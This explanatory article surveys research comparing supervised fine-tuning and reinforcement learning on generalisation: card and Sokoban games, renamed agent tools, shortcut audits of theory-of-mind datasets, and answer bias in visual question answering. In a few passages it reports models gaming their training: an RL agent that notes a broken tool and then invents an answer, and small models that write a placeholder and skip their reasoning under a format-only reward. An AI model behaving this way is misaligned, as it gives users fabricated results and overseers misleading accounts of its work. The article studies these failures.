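*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its slogan. One of the paper's two tasks is a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Every training prompt includes the rule that the jack, queen and king count as 10. In the test prompts, they count as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a solution under the training rule, and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 is a solution under the test rule.

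In the other task, the model follows written directions through real streets. During training it picks compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it has to pick relative ones such as "slightly right". Both tasks also have a version with pictures, where the test can use red cards instead of black ones and other cities instead of New York.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, with SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. During RL, a program checked each answer, reported mistakes and let the model try again, up to five times in the card game. The table gives the results in percent.

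| Task and change in the test | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as pictures, relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as pictures, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as pictures, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

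The figures for relative directions are shares of single steps, not of whole routes. In the picture version, neither method completed more than 1% of the routes under the new rule. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so its three figures correspond to 3, 2 and 14 completed routes. RL's gain is large, but the apparent harm from SFT is a difference of one route.

More SFT lowered every score and RL raised every one, though RL's gains on the new card values were small. Those gains also depended on repeated attempts. On the text version of the card game, RL added 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten. The expert answers used for SFT contained no second attempts, so only RL gave the model practice at revising its answers.

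Chu and colleagues conclude that the memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. As a check, they fine-tuned a model on records of imperfect play, including mistakes and the checker's messages, and its score under the new card values still fell. But the records apparently used the same rule throughout, even though the attempts varied, so the result does not show how training on more varied rules would have affected the score.

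The card test also changes two things at once. A model must apply the new rule and calculate with card values above 10, which were absent from its training data. The two changed-rule prompts that Chu and colleagues print are also contradictory. They give the new values, but their description of the answer format still counts the face cards as 10. If the prompts used in the test did the same, they made the new rule harder to follow for both methods.

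One failure they cite from the street task suggests a simple cause. The prompt allowed only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", but the model answered "northwest".

### An environment that accepts the old names

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether fine-tuned models had lost the skill or were only ignoring the instructions. They used the 24 card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

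Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with the next move of a solution found by a search program. The training prompts always called the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. Some test prompts renamed them as digits, letters or arbitrary symbols (\* for up, & for down, 1 for left and M for right). Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and Llama solved 92%, but neither solved any of the renamed ones.

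To explain the zeros, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment. Its prompt tells the model to answer with digits, but the game itself accepts only the old words. A model that answers "Up" makes an illegal move in the renamed game and a legal one in the fake game. The two tests together separate three kinds of model:

| Model | Renamed game | Fake game |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well and uses the new names | High | Zero |
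| Plays well but uses the old names | Zero | High |
| Plays badly | Low | Low |

Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles in the fake environment and Llama 90%, almost as many as in the ordinary game, so the names alone explain the scores of zero. Lin and colleagues also found that the share of answers using a name the prompt allowed started high and fell rapidly during fine-tuning. The models could therefore follow such instructions at first, and training made them do so less often.

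It is easy to see why nothing in the training data prevents this. Let s be the position on the board, r the instructions and r₀ the one set of instructions used in training. Compare a model f(s, r), which reads the instructions, with a model

g(s) = f(s, r₀),

which always assumes the old ones. Because r equals r₀ in every training example, the two models make the same predictions and have the same loss. They differ only when somebody changes r.

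The usual search for leaks would miss this shortcut because it looks for features that correlate with the answer, such as the word "altogether", and instructions that never vary have no such correlation. A partial-input test would be more useful. A new model trained on the boards alone, without the list of moves, should do about as well as one trained on the whole prompt, which would show that the training examples can be solved without reading the list.

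### Different names in every prompt

To remove the shortcut, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each Sokoban example to replace Up, Down, Left and Right, and stated their meanings in the prompt. The model g(s) can no longer do well, because the right word now depends on r. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7 for the jack, 8 for the queen and 9 for the king.

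They also tested these models on harder puzzles than those in training, which had one box on a 6 × 6 grid. The harder puzzles had a 10 × 10 grid, a second box, or both. Some models trained on solutions with a written chain of thought instead of on answers alone. In the table, each figure for renamed or harder puzzles is the average of three tests, in percent.

| Training | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, renamed | Qwen, harder | Llama, ordinary | Llama, renamed | Llama, harder |
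|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 | 92 | 0 | 30 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 91 | 88 | 26 |
| Written steps | 100 | 58 | 46 | 99 | 32 | 47 |
| Written steps, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 57 | 99 | 96 | 52 |
| RL | 90 | 67 | 27 | 43 | 19 | 8 |

Varied prompts raised success on renamed puzzles from zero to 88%. Success in the fake environment fell to zero, as it should when a model stops using the old names. But the models had learned to read the instructions without learning to plan further ahead, and they got slightly worse at harder puzzles.

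Written steps helped mainly with planning, mostly in puzzles with a second box. On the small grid with two boxes, they raised Qwen's success rate from 35% to 57% and Llama's from 30% to 58%. On the large grid with one box, Llama improved from 53% to 60% but Qwen fell from 64% to 53%. Steps alone only partly protected against renaming. Qwen succeeded 80% of the time with digits but 22% with arbitrary symbols, and Llama still solved 32% of the puzzles in the fake environment, which means it was often using the old names.

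The two remedies do not divide the work so neatly in the card game. These are Qwen's results, in percent:

| Training | Ordinary | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Written steps | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| Written steps, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
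| RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

Qwen scored 90% with written steps alone when face cards counted as 5, and varied prompts added only three percentage points. A written solution probably has to state each card's value, which would make the model apply the rule before it calculates.

The column for 11, 12 and 13 uses the same rule change as Chu and colleagues. Varied prompts alone raised Qwen's score from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. When face cards counted as 5, a number the models knew well, the same training raised Llama's score from 0% to 64%. Most of the remaining failure on 11, 12 and 13 therefore seems to come from calculating with unfamiliar numbers. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. This is true for Sokoban's renamed moves and for familiar card values, but the original card test required written steps as well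 as varied prompts.

### Does better data make RL unnecessary?

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT on well-designed data can match or beat RL without RL's resource-intensive trial and error. Their evidence is strong for the fixed-prompt explanation but weaker for this broader claim.

The main difficulty is that the written solutions came from a model trained with RL. Lin and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-8B, which is newer than either of the models they were fine-tuning, on each game. They then sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones, so SFT copied the results of RL's trial and error. The experiments with varied prompts and bare answers do not have this problem, since ordinary programs found those answers.

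The RL models in the tables were also weak baselines. They had only ten steps of SFT on written solutions before RL. In Sokoban, they earned the full reward for choosing the expert's move, not for solving the puzzle, so an equally good alternative counted as a mistake. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles after this training, which suggests that the RL had largely failed. Even so, RL-trained Llama scored 37% on five-card games, against 23% for the best SFT version.

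For each method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the best average score across the ordinary and changed tests, excluding the fake test. A developer who does not know how the instructions will change cannot choose a checkpoint this way. This matters in practice because, when models were trained on answers only, success on changed instructions typically rose briefly and then collapsed. Selecting checkpoints this way probably inflates every method's scores, but it cannot have produced the jump from 0% to 88%.

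In the fake environment for the card game, Llama scored 68%, close to its 71% in the ordinary game, which fits the explanation. But Qwen scored 1%, compared with 61% in the ordinary game, so it was evidently not using the old card values. It still solved 23% of games when face cards counted as 5. Something other than a frozen prompt must explain most of its errors.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two games and two models. They also describe the Sokoban data inconsistently. The main text says that all training puzzles had one box on a 6 × 6 grid, but an appendix describes generating puzzles with up to two boxes on grids of up to 10 × 10. If the training set included the larger puzzles, the tests on harder puzzles would be weaker evidence of generalisation.

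Another possible explanation for RL's advantage is that it usually changes a model less than SFT does, which might preserve the ability to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to SFT,

α‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the model's original parameters, θ for its current ones and α for the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5, Llama solved 48–67% of renamed Sokoban puzzles instead of none, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the same penalty cut its ordinary score from 71% to 15%. Staying close to the original model does protect instruction-following, but varied prompts protected it better and at much less cost.

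### Renamed tools

The same fault occurs in agents, which are language models that issue commands or call software tools. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the commands in 16 environments but kept the description of what each command does. AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on recorded sessions with the old names, scored 61.2 on a simulated shopping site. Its score fell to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, improved from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with symbols.

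Most of the differences were smaller. On a set of simulated household tasks, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names, but lowered it from 49 to 44 with one kind of new name and from 45 to 36 with the other. Renaming can also hurt models without this training. GPT-5-mini's score on the shopping site dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 when the commands became symbols.

RL does not always prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) used RL to train small language models on a single prompt wording. Two of the models succeeded in over 90% of household tasks with that wording, but success dropped markedly when the same information came in a different order or format.

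Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain why in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. As long as the tools stay the same, an agent that reads their descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same rewards as one that recognises their names. This is the argument about f and g, with a reward in place of the loss.

Tajdini and colleagues also doubt that varied prompts are a complete remedy. An agent that has trained on many different tool names may cope with new names and still rely on a tool's position in the list. It can do well on every variation in its training data and fail on a kind of change that nobody included. They therefore show the model each task in two versions, with different labels and a different order, and penalise it for choosing differently. In simplified form, the training objective becomes

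L = L_task + λ Σₐ p′(a) log [ p′(a) / p(a) ],

where p(a) is the probability that the model picks tool a in one version, p′(a) is the probability that it picks the equivalent tool in the other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two choices agree. Kinds of change that were absent from training reduced the accuracy of an RL-trained agent by nearly 25%, and the new method recovered 10.5%. Much of the loss remained.

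### What RL still adds

Some comparisons on equal terms do favour RL. Lv, Wu and colleagues (*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, 2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with SFT and with RL on 6,050 tool-using tasks, until both did well in the unchanged environment. They then renamed tools, changed what tools did, or kept a familiar name but stated in the description that the tool must not be used. Both models got worse, but the SFT model lost more accuracy and called the wrong tool more often. When a tool's reply contained an instruction to use a different tool, the RL model switched, while the SFT model often carried on as if the call had succeeded.

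Both models failed badly when they had to use the tools in the reverse of the order they had learned. Both also tended to answer when a necessary tool had broken down and no answer was possible. The RL model's output often mentioned the failure and then gave a made-up answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that its training rewarded only completed tasks and so gave it no incentive to decline.

Changing the SFT data fixed much of this. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the examples by rewording tool names and descriptions, inserting unexpected replies followed by a proper recovery, and adding breakdowns where the right response was to decline. The drop in accuracy on forbidden tools with familiar names shrank from 50.4 points to 4.1, and the drop on reversed tool order shrank from 28.0 to 9.8. The model went from declining 0.2% of impossible tasks to declining 99.6%, though the new examples had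 taught it to decline in such cases. Lv and colleagues did not train an RL model on similarly varied tasks, so it is unclear whether RL would keep its lead.

One argument for RL is that it also learns from failures. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge*, 2026) compares RL with SFT on a model's own successful attempts, in a task where a program can check whether each step is valid.

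The SFT model picked up many invalid steps that happened to appear in attempts with the right answer. RL reduced these steps because failed attempts counted against the steps they contained.

Two papers also give theoretical arguments. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses finding a path through a network of points. It proves that SFT learns which next point tends to appear with each combination of current point and destination in the training paths. If the data contain routes from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, the model does not combine them into a route from A to C. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. In one exception among its experiments, an SFT model beat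 the RL models on a test of graduate-level science.

Both results concern what the demonstrations leave out, so they are compatible with the view that better data would help. *CARL* (2026) gives a similar explanation for RL's lead on planning problems, where the SFT data often gave one bare answer although several plans would have worked. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, instead attribute the problem to the SFT objective. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a token to which the model assigns low probability gets a disproportionately large weight. They change the objective to stabilise these updates.

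The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL typically trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse. SFT on as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, did about as well as RL. Training on a mixture of sources did better still.

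In that best mixture, however, 90% of the solutions came from the model that had already been through RL. As in the two games, SFT could teach a model what another had learned through RL, which is useful but still requires RL. Part of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model fine-tuned on another model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scoring program did not recognise the format of its answers.

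Developers seldom have to choose between SFT and RL, and the two methods depend on each other. Chu and colleagues found that RL failed completely without some SFT first, because their base model wrote long, rambling replies that the checker could not score. RL also failed to fix a model that had received too much SFT on the old rule. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points for RL than late ones.

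The variety of the SFT data still matters when RL follows. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different selections from one pool of correct Sokoban solutions, then received the same RL. With 64 attempts per puzzle, the copy trained on varied solutions solved 53.6% of new boards, compared with 31.4% for the copy trained on similar ones.

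## Stories about beliefs: auditing a dataset before training on it

Comparing SFT with RL on a dataset that contains a shortcut can be misleading, because both methods may learn the shortcut. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* when they fine-tuned models on stories about what characters believe. The trained model scored over 95% on the most complicated questions but only 89.5% on the simpler ones.

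Stories about beliefs test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is a second-order one. *Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset with questions up to the fourth order. A program writes the dataset's stories from templates. Characters enter a room together, see where an object is, and leave one at a time. Each may move the object before leaving.

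### One story, solved twice

Here is a story of this type from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, without its irrelevant details:

- Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William enter the TV room. The tomato is in the red envelope.
- Ella leaves.
- Mila moves the tomato to the blue bathtub and leaves.
- Benjamin leaves.
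- Gracie moves the tomato to the red bucket and leaves.
- William moves it back to the red envelope and leaves.
- Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub.
- Question: Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?

Ella left while the tomato was in the red envelope. Under Hi-ToM's instructions, people tend to trust anyone who left the room after them, so she now believes Benjamin, and Benjamin knows it. But William did not hear their conversation. He saw Ella leave and knows that Benjamin saw it too, so he thinks Benjamin thinks Ella still believes the tomato is in the red envelope. Gracie knows this about William and did not hear the conversation either, so the answer is the red envelope.

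Zhong and colleagues found a much simpler rule, which is to answer with the place where the object was when the "outermost" character left. If "outermost" means the last person named in the question, here Ella, the rule also gives the red envelope. They report that it correctly answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

The word "outermost" is ambiguous. If it means Gracie, whose thought contains all the others, the rule gives the wrong answer, the red bucket. If it means the last person named, the rule fails on another story in Lu and colleagues' paper. Answering with the object's location when the first of the named characters leaves works for both stories.

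This version of the rule follows from tracking beliefs in a story with one scene and no conversations. While all the named characters are in the room, they see the same events and see one another watching. Once Ella leaves, nothing in the room can change what she thinks or what the others think she thinks, so any chain of beliefs that includes her is fixed from then on. The rule fails when characters learn things in other ways. If Benjamin had publicly told Ella about the blue bathtub, everyone would know that she believed him, and the correct answer would be the blue bathtub, but the rule would still give the red envelope. Half of Hi-ToM's stories contain private or public claims, so the rule's accuracy of 95% suggests that these claims seldom change the answer.

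The rule also helps explain why the questions that look hardest were the easiest. If a question names k of the five characters at random, the first person to leave is among them with probability k/5, which is 20% for first-order questions and 80% for fourth-order ones. In a one-scene story without conversations, at least 80% of fourth-order questions therefore have the same answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) counts how many distinct events each chain of beliefs depends on. For 120 fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, the average was 2.07, and only 2.5% of the questions depended on four events.

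He and colleagues had tried to rule out simple solutions. In earlier datasets, the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story, so they spread the answers fairly evenly over the whole text, with between 18.8% and 28.7% in each quarter. This balanced the position of the answer but did not remove its connection with the first exit.

### How the audit works

Zhong and colleagues turned their discovery into a procedure for checking a dataset before training on it:

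1. Pick a small set of questions with their answers, spread evenly over question types, orders and answers.
2. Show them to a language model and ask it to propose rules that might predict the answer, such as "choose the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as a short program and run it on other questions from the dataset.
4. Accept the rule as a plausible shortcut if its accuracy A satisfies A − A₀ ≥ 0.2 and the difference is statistically significant. The baseline A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher.
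5. Repeat the search three times. The dataset fails if any rule is accepted.

AFLite and Audit-Prune, the filters described earlier, detect regularities only in a chosen embedding or a fixed list of features. A language model can propose human-readable rules, including ones that involve the order of events. But the search covers only the rules the model proposes. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple rules.

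A separate check looks for cues in the wording. Let Y record whether an answer option is correct, and let Z be a simple feature of the option, such as its length or how many words it shares with the story. The mutual information of Z and Y is

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. Dividing it by H(Y), the entropy of Y, gives a score from 0 to 1, the same measure that Dziri and colleagues applied to the digits of a product. The dataset fails if the average score over all the features is at least 0.15.

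The invented word problems from the start can serve as an example, with Y as the right operation and Z as the presence of "altogether". Two cells of the table each hold 45% of the problems and the other two hold 5% each, while each operation and each value of Z has a probability of one half. With logarithms to base 2,

I = 2 × 0.45 × log(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53.

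H(Y) is 1, so the score is 0.53, well above the threshold of 0.15. A keyword that gave the right operation in 73% of problems would only just reach the threshold.

This check can miss a shortcut because it averages over features. If three other features carried no information, the average would be 0.53/4 ≈ 0.13 and the dataset would pass, even though one word correctly predicts 90% of the answers. The search for rules would probably still find such an obvious keyword.

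With the 0.2 margin, the rule accuracy at which a dataset fails also varies between datasets. Hi-ToM has 15 options per question, so chance is about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. If no answer is especially common, the dataset fails if a rule reaches 27% accuracy. A set of evenly split yes/no questions can pass even if a rule answers 69% of them correctly.

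### Four datasets that failed

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets, and four failed.

| Dataset | Rules found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Where the object was when the "outermost" character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, the only or most prominent one; for containers, the last one mentioned | 98% for rooms, 72% for containers, 87% overall |
| ToMi | The last container if the question says "really" or "now"; the first if it says "beginning" | 100% and 98%; 75% overall |
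| FANToM | "Yes" if the text names the person in question; never an option that includes "does not provide" | 85% and 100%; 86% where the rules apply |

These rules are shortcuts in different senses. If someone asks where an apple really is, the last container it was put in is the right answer. The ToMi result therefore shows that many of the dataset's questions don't concern beliefs, which matters for anyone who wants to teach belief tracking, but not that the belief questions leak their answers. The phrase "does not provide" in FANToM, by contrast, is a real artefact.

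ExploreToM's failure is surprising because a search program built its stories to be hard for existing models. But a story can be hard for a model that has not trained on the dataset and still follow a pattern that the model would easily learn in training.

The four datasets that passed, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, also ask about attitudes, desires or intentions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions answerable by tracking objects and people are especially prone to shortcuts. That is plausible, but with only eight datasets, other differences could also explain which ones passed.

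Zhong and colleagues excluded the failed datasets instead of filtering them. This is safer than deleting individual questions, which can create new regularities, but it wastes good examples. The last-container rule gets 28% of ExploreToM's container questions wrong, and training on those questions would make a model less likely to use the rule. Exclusion also left no questions above the second order, as they acknowledge.

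Changing the mixture might have saved some of this material. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which introduced ExploreToM, compared five training sets in which the share of stories with at least one question requiring theory of mind ranged from 0% to 100%. A high share was crucial for good results on ToMi.

### Training on a dataset that failed

To measure the damage, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. In one version of RL, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and in the other it answered immediately. The figures are percentages.

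| Training | ExploreToM, 3B | ExploreToM, 7B | Hi-ToM, 3B | Hi-ToM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 62.0 | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| SFT | 96.4 | 95.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| RL with reasoning | 93.2 | 94.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| RL, answer only | 95.8 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

With all three methods, the models nearly solved ExploreToM but got worse at Hi-ToM, so RL did not prevent the decline. The larger model also lost its advantage on ExploreToM. But on OpenToM, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 77.4% to 83.1% with SFT and from 83.0% to 89.1% with RL and reasoning.

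The ranking of the methods reversed too. For the 7B model, RL with reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on OpenToM, while answer-only RL did the opposite. But the three methods are only 1.8 points apart on ExploreToM, where all score close to the maximum. Any dataset that the models can nearly solve would hide differences between methods and model sizes, whether or not it contained a shortcut. A researcher using ExploreToM to choose a method could still easily pick the wrong one.

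Zhong and colleagues also had a language model grade the written reasoning from 0 to 10. After RL on ExploreToM, logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, but faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. They explain that the trained model wrote very little before answering, so it had almost no opportunity to misstate the story. The low consistency score therefore reflects missing written reasoning at least as much as bad reasoning. The score doesn't show what the network computed internally, since Bai and colleagues' multiplication model wrote no steps and still calculated correctly.

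### Can a flawed test reveal a shortcut?

Hi-ToM, the test of generalisation in this experiment, had also failed the audit. A high score on it would be weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs, because the model could have found the rule about exits instead. The models' low scores do suggest that they had not learned to track beliefs, since a model that had would do well whether or not a simpler rule also worked. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Part of the untrained model's score may have come from a habit that happened to work on Hi-ToM, and training on ExploreToM may have replaced that habit with the last-container rule, which works badly on Hi-ToM.

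Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on ExploreToM. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44.4% to 37.1%, much as in the later experiment, with the largest fall on fourth-order questions, from 34.2% to 22.5%. They also tested it on OpenToM, a useful check because that dataset passed the audit, and accuracy barely changed, from 59.2% to 60.0%. Training on ExploreToM evidently did not teach a general skill, but the OpenToM result gives no sign that it damaged one.

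*Explore Theory of Mind* reports that SFT on ExploreToM maintained or improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on five other datasets, including Hi-ToM. The studies used different models and selections of stories, and nobody has determined which difference matters. Shortcut-prone data may therefore harm a model, but won't necessarily do so.

### What RL learned from belief stories

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on Hi-ToM itself, using different orders of question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

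| RL on questions of | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. Sarangi and Salam consider this strong evidence of a shortcut, because real belief tracking should get harder as the chain gets longer. But the answers to fourth-order questions vary less, so even a model that tracked beliefs imperfectly might do better on them.

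The model trained only on fourth-order questions became much worse at the simplest questions. It may have learned to ignore the names and always give the object's location at the first exit. In one-scene stories where each character moves the object half the time and never puts it back where it was before, a model using this shortcut would score about 39%, 61%, 78% and 90% on the four orders. The trained model scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. The similarity makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it, because Hi-ToM's stories have up to three scenes and sometimes include conversations.

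On FANToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave, RL raised accuracy on yes/no questions about beliefs from 27.0% to 91.5%. When Sarangi and Salam asked the model to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.9%. A model that had learned to track what each person knew should have improved on both kinds of question.

Lu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a mixture of ExploreToM and newly generated Hi-ToM stories. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8% after RL. Instead of writing out its reasoning about the tomato story, it wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, and then gave the right answer. A slightly larger model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled.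 The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so the models lost no reward by leaving out the reasoning.

Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models kept writing full explanations. When the researchers gave the best model's explanations to GPT-4o-mini with the conclusion removed, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. They see this as a sign that the 7-billion-parameter model had learned structured belief tracking. But an explanation that only gives the object's location when Ella left would also help, so the result is compatible with the exit rule.

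In the same study, SFT on answers alone did about as well as RL. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the choice of datasets, because the methods differed clearly on data that had passed their audit.

### Training on the datasets that passed

OpenToM consists of stories, ToMATO consists of conversations, and MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with video. The table gives the accuracy of the 7B models in percent.

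| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO | MMToM | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 87.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| RL, answer only | 78.7 | 87.1 | not reported | not reported |
| RL with reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 81.1 |

On OpenToM, SFT and RL with reasoning both averaged 95.0% on first-order questions, but RL scored 87.7% on second-order questions, against 77.3% for SFT. When the models trained only on first-order questions, RL still scored higher on the unseen second-order ones, with 74.3% against 65.3%. Training on OpenToM with RL raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%, while training with SFT lowered it to 56.8%. The judged quality of the reasoning also improved with RL. Logical consistency on OpenToM rose from 4.2 to 8.3, whereas RL on ExploreToM had almost eliminated it.

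This comparison doesn't settle the wider dispute over SFT and RL, because the SFT models trained only on answers and wrote no reasoning. When neither method used reasoning, SFT did better than RL on both datasets where that comparison is available. RL's advantage therefore came from combining it with written reasoning, and SFT on worked solutions might have gained much of the same advantage. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this because worked solutions are expensive to collect and they wanted both methods to learn from the same information.

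They also checked whether models trained on the approved datasets had picked up shortcuts that the audit missed. They had GPT-5 make small edits to the test stories that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, the edits lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 66.0% for models trained with SFT and from 89.1% to 81.2% for models trained with RL with reasoning. On ToMATO, the edits lowered accuracy by 14.1 and 4.7 points, respectively.

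From these two accuracies, they calculate the smallest possible share of originally solved stories that a model also solved after the edit:

(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before.

Out of 100 OpenToM stories, the RL model solved about 89 before the edits and failed about 19 after them. Even if all 19 failures were among the 89, it still solved about 70 of those 89 after the edits, or 79%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 59% for the SFT model.

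Some edits left the right answer unclear, and Zhong and colleagues found that these edits caused most of the RL model's remaining errors. They may also explain part of the drop after SFT. But both models were tested on the same edited stories, and the SFT model lost more than twice as many points, so unclear edits alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The SFT model had probably learned cues from OpenToM that the audit's rules did not capture.

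## Video questions answered without the video

The audit of belief stories could find only rules that a language model had proposed. Questions about pictures and videos can be checked more directly, with a partial-input test that leaves out the picture or video.

Many questions in VQA, an early dataset of 614,000 questions that people wrote about photographs, could be answered correctly without seeing the photograph. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the photographs and people seldom ask about a clock tower when the picture has none.

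### Two pictures for every question

Goyal and colleagues balanced the questions one by one, because the first words of a question would still have predicted its answer if "yes" and "no" had only been made equally common across the whole dataset. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The workers picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question for that photograph. As with other counterfactual pairs, a model that ignores the part that changes, here the photograph, gets at least one of the two answers wrong.

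Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. They usually failed, for example, when asked for a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. These gaps help explain why a model given only the question still got 67% of the balanced yes/no questions right. It would have got about 50% if every question had been paired with two photographs that had opposite answers.

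The winner of the 2016 VQA competition scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Retraining it on the same amount of balanced data raised its score on the balanced questions to 56.1%. Using all the balanced data, about twice as much, raised that score to 59.1%, so adding data helped at least as much as balancing it.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) divided the original questions differently, so that the common answers in training were no longer common in the test. For example, the most frequent sport was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. All the existing models did much worse on this new test.

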